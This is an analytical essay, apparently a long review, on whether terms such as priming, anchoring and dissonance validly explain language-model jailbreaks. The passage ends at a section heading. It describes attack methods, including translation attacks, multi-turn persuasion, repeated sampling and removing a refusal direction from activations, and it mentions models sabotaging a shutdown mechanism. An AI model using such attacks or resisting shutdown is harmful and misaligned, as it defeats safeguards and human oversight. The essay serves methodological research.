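# Do psychological constructs such as priming explain the safety failures of language models?

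## Language models, refusals and the psychological words used for their failures

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Their developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. This training sometimes fails, and a model that refuses a question in one conversation may answer it in another. Researchers looking for the reason often borrow terms from psychology. They write that earlier text primed the model, that a number anchored it, that a small concession put it under pressure to stay consistent, or that it went through cognitive dissonance. Psychologists introduced these terms to describe people, and it is an open question whether the terms explain what goes wrong inside a network or only describe the failures from outside.

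### How the context changes the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works from a context: all the text that precedes the next token, including the model's own earlier replies. From the context the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

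p_i = e^(u_i) / Σ_j e^(u_j)

so that tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities and all the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

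The system then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts the calculation again. In the textbook's example, adding "all" raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The same context gives the same answer each time only when the temperature is close to zero.

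This calculation uses everything in the context: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and whatever the model has already written. The weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout the conversation. A model's first reply can therefore affect its fifth even though the network has not changed. This is enough to explain why earlier text has any influence, without supposing that the model has a mood or a commitment. The direction and strength of that influence depend on what the weights encode.

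Language models also often do better on a task when the prompt contains a few worked examples, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin define it as learning that improves performance without updating the model's parameters. They add that examples with wrong answers can still help, apparently because examples mostly convey the task and the format of the output. A cue in the context may therefore work by indicating what kind of text comes next, which is an alternative to every psychological account of why a cue changed a model's behaviour.

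### Refusals, jailbreaks and compliance rates

Developers train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Finally, in preference alignment, developers supply pairs of replies, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and adjust the model towards the accepted one. In the textbook's example, which uses a question about embezzling money, the accepted reply declines and the rejected one starts to explain. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a refusal is a reply that declines such a request.

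The wording of refusals changes from one generation of models to the next. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of the pragmatics of refusals, found that models decline firmly and on moral grounds, and that recent models apologise much less. These changes can affect measured refusal rates because researchers often count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which the model does what the user asked; researchers who build attacks call it the attack success rate. A judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, decides which trials count, and the choice of judge can greatly change the rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three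 small open-weight models. One attack, translation into languages with little training text, scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the reply contained no refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model rated whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers then read one model's final replies to 50 of the translated requests, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

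The same study shows why it is misleading to say flatly that a model "refuses" a request, since refusal here is a matter of probability. Llama 2-7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests, according to every judge, when asked each one once with no attack. Nguyen and colleagues then sent each identical request 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the stricter language-model judge, and all of them did according to the phrase-matching judge, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

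Psychological claims about jailbreaks nearly always rest on a difference between two attack success rates, so problems in measuring those rates affect the claims too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates support a comparison if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Jailbreak papers do something similar when they give one method many attempts and another only one. An attack that imitates a human persuasion technique over several messages may beat a single blunt question simply because it had more chances.

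### Changing the inside of a model and watching the output

A language model turns the context into logits through many layers of intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model's weights can record the activations. They can also change them, by adding a list of numbers at some layer or removing a component, and see how the output differs. This gives better evidence about causes than a correlation between activations and behaviour, because the researcher has changed one thing and kept the text the same.

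Structural priming is a harmless example from grammar. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and they tend to reuse whichever pattern they have just encountered. Language models do too. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, fed a model strings of sentences that shared a verb and a pattern. They recorded the activations at the verb of the last sentence, where the two patterns diverge, and averaged them over ten strings. Then they added this average to the activations for a new sentence with nothing before it. They measured the model's preference as the probability of the "to her" version divided by the summed probability of both versions.

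In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, adding activations taken from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preference towards the pattern they came from for all 22 verbs. Activations from layer 10 did not do so reliably. With activations from the later layers, the model behaved as if it had read a prime when the text contained none, but they reproduced only part of the context's effect. In ordinary priming, an unexpected pairing of verb and pattern has a stronger effect, and Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce this with the added activations alone.

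In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of several open-weight models that carries refusal. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general ability tests changed little. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) cite the study as a precedent in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence for claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI.

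### Four words from psychology

In psychology, priming is the influence of one stimulus on a person's response to a later one, without conscious intention. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" (the target) faster after "doctor" (the prime) than after "bread".

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement, most often a numerical estimate, to shift towards a starting value, called the anchor. According to Noba, an open psychology textbook, the anchor may be arbitrary, and people adjust too little from it.

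Consistency pressure is people's tendency to follow one freely chosen act with another in keeping with it. Its best-known form is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, an experimental paper on blood donation, this pressure arises only if people feel free to refuse and have no outside reason for agreeing. The paper also notes that studies have not consistently replicated the commitment effect.

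Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, values or actions conflict. According to the theory, this discomfort drives them to reduce the conflict, for instance by changing a belief or explaining away an action.

The four terms have different requirements. Priming requires only that one stimulus affects the response to another, which a network could easily satisfy. The foot-in-the-door effect, as psychologists explain it, requires a sense of having chosen freely, and dissonance requires an unpleasant state that motivates change. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to find language in apes, similarly argues that an agent deceives only if it privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts while conveying a false one. The paper advises caution with the word "deception" where experimenters cannot establish this.

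### One vocabulary, very different claims

In papers on language models, uses of these words range from having no psychological intent to offering a full theory of the failure. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, use "priming context" to mean only the text that a model starts from.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a paper about models that decline harmless requests, borrows from psychology more loosely. It cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work on anchoring to support the hypothesis that the system prompt strongly affects how often a model refuses. Preliminary experiments supported this. But the prompts told the model how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such instructions. Human anchoring is striking because even an irrelevant number has an effect. The work on anchoring suggested the hypothesis, but the result can be explained without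 it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) state in *Foot In The Door* that a model facing a malicious question "experiences a form of cognitive dissonance", and that jailbreaks work by resolving it in the wrong direction. This is a causal claim, but the paper compares one attack's compliance rate with those of others, which can show that a method works without showing why.

Some writing moves from a weaker claim about attacks to a stronger one about models. *Bridging Human Deception to AI Exploitation* (2026), a review of 222 studies, reports that many attacks resemble the ways people deceive each other. It also promises a "psychological blueprint" of why the attacks succeed, which would require an account of the models themselves. A jailbreak can read like a confidence trick and still work through an unrelated mechanism.

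### Effect, functional analogue or shared mechanism

A psychological label for a model's behaviour can be read in three ways. In the most modest reading, it names an effect in which output of one kind becomes more probable after text of another kind. Structural priming in language models is an effect in this sense, whatever produces it. Even in this reading, the label needs a definite measure. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) treats priming as how context shapes the words, meanings and structures a model goes on to generate, and relates it to in-context learning. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a test of what it calls unconscious adaptation, has a language model compare two outputs and grade the "priming influence" from 0 to 100. Both papers use the word "priming", but a high score on *ImplicitMemBench* need not go with a strong effect of the kind described in *Patterns of Priming in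 Production*.

The label may instead name a functional analogue, a process in the model that plays the same causal role as the human one, whatever it is built from. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends this usage for psychological research on models. In its example, an analogue of anxiety in a model might consist of more markers of uncertainty, more negative language and more hesitation, with no bodily response to a threat. It is hard to say which parts of the role matter. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, concluded that one of the company's models has "functional emotions", and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies by asking what an emotion's function is and whether anything in the model performs it.

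The strongest reading is that people and models share a mechanism, meaning that they produce the behaviour by the same kind of computation. Similar behaviour is weak evidence for this. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that a model can solve the same task as a person using different representations and procedures, so matching output can overstate how much the two have in common. Each reading needs its own tests, but Gupta and colleagues observe that people frequently take human-like terms as statements about inner causes when the experiments have recorded only behaviour.

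This mistake matters in practice because a wrong cause suggests the wrong repair. When some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, one proposed explanation was self-preservation, which would call for training against a motive. Gupta and colleagues recount that a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives for finishing the task. Clearer instructions would therefore be the first repair to try, since training against a survival drive would not address those causes.

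Two papers on needless refusals use "anchoring" for different mechanisms. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, the anchor is the system prompt, and the remedy is to work out, while the model is answering, which tokens an extremely cautious prompt would favour and lower their probability. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses "keyword anchoring" for a link that forms in training between particular words and a stock refusal sentence. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data that tied such a sentence to a chosen word, such as "kill" or "money", and each resulting model became less compliant with requests containing its word. Models trained on refusals with a fixed opening, even one with no safety language, refused needlessly more often than models trained on explanations alone. The paper's remedy is to change the training examples so that the model learns the reason for declining without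 the boilerplate. Neither remedy draws on how people anchor, and a developer could not tell from the word "anchoring" alone which of the two to try.

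## What would show that a psychological label measures and explains something

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or suggestibility directly, so they infer them from test scores. Since the 1950s they have argued about what justifies this inference, and most of that argument also applies to language models. A researcher who writes that a model anchored, or gave in to consistency pressure, is inferring something unobserved from a difference in compliance rates.

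### What gives a construct its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and at least some must lead to things that people can observe. They called the whole system a nomological network. On this view, explaining what anxiety is means describing the part of the network around it.

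They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the researcher says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic may reply that it measures academic ambition, and deciding between them takes more evidence. The scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation.

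Likewise, a team that only wants to know which inputs get past a model's refusals can label them however it likes. But if the team claims that an input works because it creates consistency pressure, it needs the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl describe.

Cronbach and Meehl also noted that a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Researchers may revise the theory, but they then have to test the revised version on fresh data. This step is unusually easy to skip with language models, because a researcher who finds that a supposed anchor has no effect can quickly try other wordings until one works, without ever treating the failures as evidence against the theory.

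People who use a construct must also roughly agree on its network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. The two papers that use "anchoring" for different causes of needless refusal have this problem.

Psychological constructs could still apply to machines. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but call both "temperature" because theory ties both procedures to one quantity. Sweating palms can't serve as a measure of anxiety in a language model, but a state inside the model could still have many of the same lawful relations as human anxiety. Researchers would have to show that each of those relations holds.

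### Interpreting a score and causing it

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores, rather than a property of the test itself. Messick had set out this view in 1989, and it came to dominate the theory of testing. Scores depend on the respondent and the setting, so evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety in students does not show what it measures in a language model.

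Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test covers too little of the construct, as it would if a single numerical question were used to measure anchoring in general. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. A reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage, and a model may reproduce the result of a famous experiment because its training text described it. This second threat is common in jailbreak studies. A request at the end of a long conversation differs from a blunt one in length, politeness and detail, as well as in any pressure to be consistent, and each of these could change the compliance rate.

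Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, gave a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because both increase with age. But reading ability does not affect shoe size, so shoe size is not a valid test of reading. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it correlates with other attributes. Their definition also makes validity a yes-or-no matter, whereas Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called it a matter of degree.

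The stricter condition is hard to avoid when a claim is about the cause of a jailbreak, because saying that dissonance made a model comply implies that the model has something like dissonance and that it affects the reply. Psychologists can rarely check this directly in people, but researchers who can change a model's activations can check it at least partly. Those who study a commercial model without access to its activations usually have to rely on the kind of accumulated argument that Messick describes.

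A label is not valid just because it comes from psychology. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown even for people.

### Telling one construct from another

A measure of a construct should correlate strongly with other measures of that construct and weakly with measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called the first finding convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence. They observed that every test combines a trait with a method, such as an interview or ratings by classmates, and that both affect the score. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by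 at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

The results were often worse than psychologists expected. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with scores for courtesy on a word-association test. In another study, interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −0.10, so the two methods were not measuring the same thing. The interviews alone would have suggested a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated 0.64 when both were measured that way.

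An invented example shows how this could happen with language models. Suppose researchers test a large number of models for two constructs: anchoring, or how far an irrelevant number moves a model's estimates, and consistency, or how far an earlier agreement changes its later answers. They test each construct with two wordings, one asking for a choice between lettered options and the other asking for a full sentence. Suppose also that each score has the following make-up:

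score = √0.15 × construct + √0.75 × wording + √0.10 × noise

The parts are independent of each other and each has a variance of 1. The construct therefore accounts for 15% of the variation in scores, the model's habits with that wording for 75%, and noise for the rest. Two scores correlate to the extent that they share parts:

| | Anchoring, letters | Consistency, letters | Anchoring, sentence | Consistency, sentence |
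|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, letters | (0.90) | | | |
| Consistency, letters | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Anchoring, sentence | 0.15 | 0.00 | (0.90) | |
| Consistency, sentence | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between a test and its repeat. The two anchoring tests, one using lettered options and the other sentences, correlate only 0.15 with each other, so the scores mostly reflect how each model handles the format. A researcher who used only lettered options would miss this. They would find reliable scores and a correlation of 0.75 between anchoring and consistency, and might wrongly report that models have a general suggestibility.

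Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. First, correlations between two measures of one trait should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, they should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same for every method. The invented scores barely pass the second requirement, because 0.15 is more than zero, and clearly fail the third. The fourth is of little use until there are at least three traits.

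The distinction between trait and method is not always clear. Campbell and Fiske concede that one tester may want to remove a response habit that another wants to measure as a trait. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of their framework, lists ambiguity about this distinction among the problems of later statistical versions. For example, a fictional setting is incidental wording in a study of anchoring but the main subject in a study of role-play. Researchers need to decide whether such a feature is part of the trait or the method before they see the results.

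*From Prompts to Constructs*, Zhicheng Lin's article for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, describes several cases in which wording had effects this large on real models. Oh and Demberg found in 2025 that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had appeared to hold. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the models' judgements. Other studies found that changes in spacing, punctuation or the order of examples could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it.

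Newer models have since replaced many of those in these studies and may be less sensitive to wording. Lin reports that instruction tuning reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it. A researcher who tests only one wording still cannot tell whether the wording or the construct produced the result.

Discriminant evidence matters more as the list of constructs grows. In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw on a taxonomy of 154 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement, and attribute some differences in compliance to synergy or "cognitive conflict" between biases. A list of 154 biases contains 11,781 pairs, and testing each bias with two wordings would give 47,278 correlations. Researchers don't need all of these, but to claim that one particular bias caused a model to comply, they need some evidence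 against the most similar alternatives.

Different biases should strengthen or weaken under different conditions, so one way to tell them apart is to vary those conditions. In anchoring, a higher number should produce a higher estimate. Authority bias, excessive trust in a source because of its status, should weaken once the reader learns the source is an impostor. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one chance outcome makes another outcome due, so it applies only to requests that involve such a run. If changing the number, the source and the run makes no difference but changing the length of the text does, length explains the results better than any of the three biases.

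Researchers could also ask people who do not know the intended labels to sort the texts by bias. If the sorters do no better than chance, the texts do not represent distinct biases. Success would show that human readers can recognise the biases, though the model may still be responding to something else. As a third check, researchers could use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many scores. If most of the 154 scores reflected a general readiness to comply, most of the labels would be redundant.

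### Lin's two kinds of validity

Lin's dual-validity framework combines the work on test scores with a separate tradition on experiments. It takes five sources of evidence from the work on test scores. Content evidence shows whether the prompts cover the construct, and response-process evidence shows whether the answers arise the way the interpretation assumes. Evidence from internal structure shows whether items that should go together do so. Evidence from relations to other variables includes convergent and discriminant evidence. The fifth source is the consequences of using the interpretation, which for a jailbreak would include the fix a developer then tries.

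Lin gives an example of why response processes matter. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a series of tests of reasoning about other minds. Llama 2-70B did poorly on most of them but beat people and GPT-4 on a difficult one about social blunders. The model tended to answer that a character did not know something, whatever the story implied, and on this test that was the right answer. It did not adjust when the researchers changed the stories to imply that the character did know. Similarly, a model that tends to say yes to everything could look susceptible to every kind of persuasion.

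The framework takes four types of validity from work on experiments. Internal validity concerns whether the manipulation caused the result, or whether something else that changed along with it did. Lin cites an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated customers. When they raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too, and the simulated customers at first became more likely to buy. The results became plausible when the researchers told the model that the price change was an experimental intervention, though this explanation may itself change what the model simulates. Likewise, a jailbreak prompt designed to apply a particular pressure may also lead a model to infer a different user, purpose or setting.

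External validity concerns whether the result holds for other wordings, tasks and models. Construct validity concerns whether the manipulation and the outcome represent what the theory describes. For example, a researcher may try to create social pressure by telling a model that everyone agrees with a statement. The model may then be more likely to agree because agreement often follows such remarks in the training text, without anything like a wish to belong.

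Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the analysis supports the result. A thousand replies from one model are not equivalent to a thousand human participants. Suppose they come from ten wordings, with 100 replies each, and that replies to the same wording have a correlation of 0.2. For estimating an average across wordings, they then carry only as much information as about 48 independent replies:

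1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 48

Selective reporting makes matters worse. If a researcher runs separate tests of 20 wordings that have no effect, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work.

Lin requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Using a model as a tool, for instance to sort texts, mainly requires accuracy and reliability. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms also requires evidence about the construct. Using a model to simulate people requires that its responses match data from a specified human population, even when the wording changes. Lin requires the most evidence for cognitive modelling, the claim that a model's internal processes resemble human ones and can help explain them.

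In Lin's workflow, only cognitive modelling requires researchers to intervene inside the model. This standard is too lenient for many explanations of jailbreaks. Saying that a dissonance-like state caused a failure is a claim about a process inside the model, even if it implies nothing about human minds.

### The compliance rate as a measurement

The outcome of a jailbreak experiment needs validating as much as the manipulation does. The benchmark study by Nguyen and colleagues has already shown how much can depend on the judge, and a little algebra shows when a judge's errors matter most. Let c be the true compliance rate, s the share of compliant replies that the judge recognises, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as compliant. Then

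measured rate = c × s + (1 − c) × f

Suppose s is 0.90 and f is 0.05. If a manipulation raises true compliance from 10% to 30%, the measured rate rises from 13.5% to 30.5%. The measured increase is 17 percentage points instead of 20, but it is in the right direction. Now suppose the manipulation leaves true compliance at 10% but makes the refusals longer and friendlier, so that f rises to 0.20. The measured rate then doubles from 13.5% to 27%.

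Researchers therefore need to check an automated judge against human readers separately in each condition of the experiment. Lin's advice on models that label text also applies here. Researchers should refine the judge's instructions on one set of hand-labelled examples, test them on another, and report how much the results change with the judge's prompt. Raw agreement with human readers can mislead. If only 5% of replies comply, a judge that calls every reply a refusal agrees with the readers 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, would be zero for this judge.

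Many judges rate responses on a scale, and the researcher chooses the lowest score that counts as compliance. This choice can reverse a comparison. For example, one manipulation might get the top rating of 5 on 20% of requests and a 4 on another 5%, while a second gets a 5 on 10% and a 4 on 25%. The first has the higher compliance rate if only a 5 counts (20% to 10%), but the second does if a 4 also counts (35% to 25%). A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the ratings can therefore choose which manipulation appears more effective.

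Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a success. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its refusals as compliance. If the errors are independent and one success in 50 attempts is enough, the experiment will record a success on 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of requests. Many attempts can also hide a real difference, because success rates of 5% and 10% per attempt become 92.3% and 99.5% after 50 attempts. Researchers should therefore report the success rate per attempt alongside the rate over all attempts.

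### Redescribing a failure and explaining it

An effect can pass all these checks while its label explains nothing. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained in 1998 that almost anything passed as a theory in his field. *Theories in Psychology* (2013), a commentary on his paper, quotes his account of "one-word explanations", in which a broad noun related to the phenomenon takes the place of a theory. Gigerenzer's *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010) lists circular restatements of the phenomenon as another substitute for theory. In the best-known example, a would-be doctor in a Molière play explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

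Suppose a model grants a small request and then a larger one, and a researcher attributes the second reply to "consistency pressure". If the only evidence for the pressure is the second reply, the explanation is circular. The researcher can avoid this by deriving a prediction that does not also follow from a rival explanation. In people, consistency pressure depends on feeling free to refuse. A similar process in a model should therefore have less effect when the system prompt orders the model to grant the first request than when it leaves the choice open. If earlier agreement merely makes further agreement more probable as text, that instruction should make little difference.

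In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a similar warning about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that the programmer has no evidence that the part does what the word means when applied to people. One way to guard against this is to replace the name with a meaningless one. If a paper attributes jailbreaks to "dissonance", a reader can substitute "state 17" throughout and see what the experiments still establish about it.

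A borrowed term can be useful before anyone has validated it. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the notion of temperature began with how hot or cold objects felt to the touch. People came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with that sensation, and later treated them as the better standard. "Priming" could likewise start as a rough name for something in language models and become more exact, provided that researchers use later measurements to revise its meaning, or drop the term if the measurements count as evidence against it.

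### Tests for an effect, an analogue and a shared mechanism

A psychological label may name an effect, a functional analogue, or a mechanism that models share with people. Each kind of claim has to pass the tests for the kinds before it as well as its own, so a claim about a shared mechanism has to pass all the tests below.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Compare the cue with a control text that matches it in length, topic, number of turns and attempts | The control changes compliance just as much |
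| Effect | Repeat the experiment with several wordings, formats and models | The effect depends on one wording |
| Effect | Check the judge against human readers in each condition | The difference disappears when people read the replies |
| Functional analogue | Vary the conditions that strengthen or weaken the human effect | Compliance does not follow them |
| Functional analogue | Measure rival constructs and general readiness to comply as well | The scores rise and fall together |
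| Functional analogue | Change the proposed internal state and keep the text the same | Compliance does not change, or unrelated behaviour changes just as much |
| Shared mechanism | Compare intermediate steps and patterns of error with those of people | The model reaches the same answer by a different route |

The control text is hard to write because removing a cue often removes information too. If an earlier exchange contains both a small concession and useful background on the topic, deleting the exchange removes both. A better control keeps the background and leaves out only the concession. If no single control can do this, several controls with different flaws are more informative than a direct request with nothing before it.

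Varying the conditions gives stronger evidence for an analogue than a single matching effect does, but language models learn from text by and about people, so they may reproduce both a human effect and its dependence on those conditions. The table therefore also requires an intervention inside the model. Adding the proposed state should produce the behaviour without the cue, and blocking the state should weaken the behaviour when the cue is present. Adding unrelated activations of the same size provides a control, since any large enough disturbance can change a model's replies.

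An intervention can also succeed only partly, as in Zhou and colleagues' structural priming experiment. Such a result is good evidence that the activations carry some of the effect, but it leaves the rest unexplained.

The claim that a model produces a behaviour in the same way as people requires a well-supported account of how people produce it. Psychologists do not have one for some of the best-known priming effects, because later experiments failed to find the effects.

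## Priming in people: which findings collapsed and which held

In a chapter on priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that reading a word brings related words to mind more easily, and that reading words about old age makes students walk more slowly. Researchers have since confirmed the first effect in tens of thousands of people, but independent attempts to reproduce the second, and dozens of effects like it, have failed. A paper that says earlier text "primed" a language model could be comparing the model's behavior to either kind of effect.

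### What each kind of priming measures

In semantic priming, a word such as "doctor" helps people recognise a related word such as "nurse". Participants see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that priming saved only 23 to 25 milliseconds in a large earlier study of English. The usual explanation is spreading activation. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes memory as resembling a web of related concepts, in which activity at one concept spreads to its neighbours.

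This activity fades fast. In a 1997 study, semantic priming disappeared from the word-or-nonword task once more than 15 seconds separated prime and target, but effects lasted longer when people had to judge what the words meant. Psychologists cited the study in comments on a blog post about replicability, Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017).

In repetition priming, the prime and the target are the same item, such as a word, and people respond faster the second time. Psychologists disagree about whether the first encounter temporarily activates the word's existing entry in memory or creates a new memory trace. When an experimenter flashes the first word too briefly for people to notice, the speedup lasts only seconds.

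Structural priming affects which sentence pattern people choose, and it can last longer. Bock and Griffin found in 2000 that it persisted across ten unrelated sentences, which activity that dies away in seconds does not easily explain. They proposed that it is a form of implicit learning, in which each sentence slightly and permanently adjusts the system that produces the next one. A related account is that people learn how likely a pattern is to recur. *Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition* describes a way to test this. Two groups of Chinese learners of English read the same number of sentences of one type, but only one group reads them in clusters. If priming comes from learned expectations, the group that read clusters should be readier for a repeat later.

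Behavioural priming is the much bolder claim that incidental cues change what people do minutes later in an unrelated setting. Its theorists start from spreading activation and add a link from perception to action. William James wrote in 1890 that thinking of a movement tends to set it off. If people also use the same mental representations to perceive an action and to perform it, then reading about an action, or about a type of person known for it, could make them more likely to perform it without deciding to.

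### A slower walk down the corridor

The best-known evidence for that link comes from Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*. They gave 30 New York University students what looked like a language test, in which students made a four-word sentence from each set of five scrambled words. Some students, chosen at random, got words associated with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "forgetful", but none that referred to slowness. The experimenter then thanked each student and pointed out the lift. Someone who seemed to be waiting for a professor secretly timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor.

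Students who had unscrambled the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average to walk the distance, and the others took 7.30. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 more students and got 8.20 and 7.23. They also asked 19 other students about the words, and only one had noticed the theme. That student could not say how it might affect behaviour. In a separate check with 33 students, they found no sign that the old-age words made people sad or tired. The effect was much larger than in semantic priming, since it added almost a second to a seven-second walk, while semantic priming changes the response time to a word by a fortieth of a second.

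In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, so the primed students were slightly faster, not slower as predicted. Given how much the times varied, the data are compatible with priming slowing students by up to about half a second, but not by a full second.

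Doyen and colleagues then asked whether the people running the experiment could have produced the original result. They recruited ten new experimenters, who tested 50 students. In an hour-long briefing, they told half of the experimenters that primed students would walk slowly and the other half that primed students would walk fast. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who walked at the predicted speed. The experimenters knew which students had received the old-age words, and they timed the walks by stopwatch while the sensors timed them too.

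| What the experimenter expected | Timing method | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slow walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Fast walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Fast walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The apparent speeding-up in the last row was a timing error, since the sensors did not register it. The slowdown in the first row was real, but it appeared only when the experimenter expected it. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the primes alone were not enough and that something in the experimenters' behavior also had to suggest the same response. Each group had only five experimenters, so differences between individual experimenters could explain part of the result.

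It is also uncertain whether the experimenter's expectations explain the 1996 result. The original paper reported one precaution to keep the experimenter from knowing each student's group, though Doyen and colleagues wrote that it reported none. The experimenter packed the tests beforehand and picked packets at random. But Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the test was enough to reveal the group.

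### Professors and soccer hooligans

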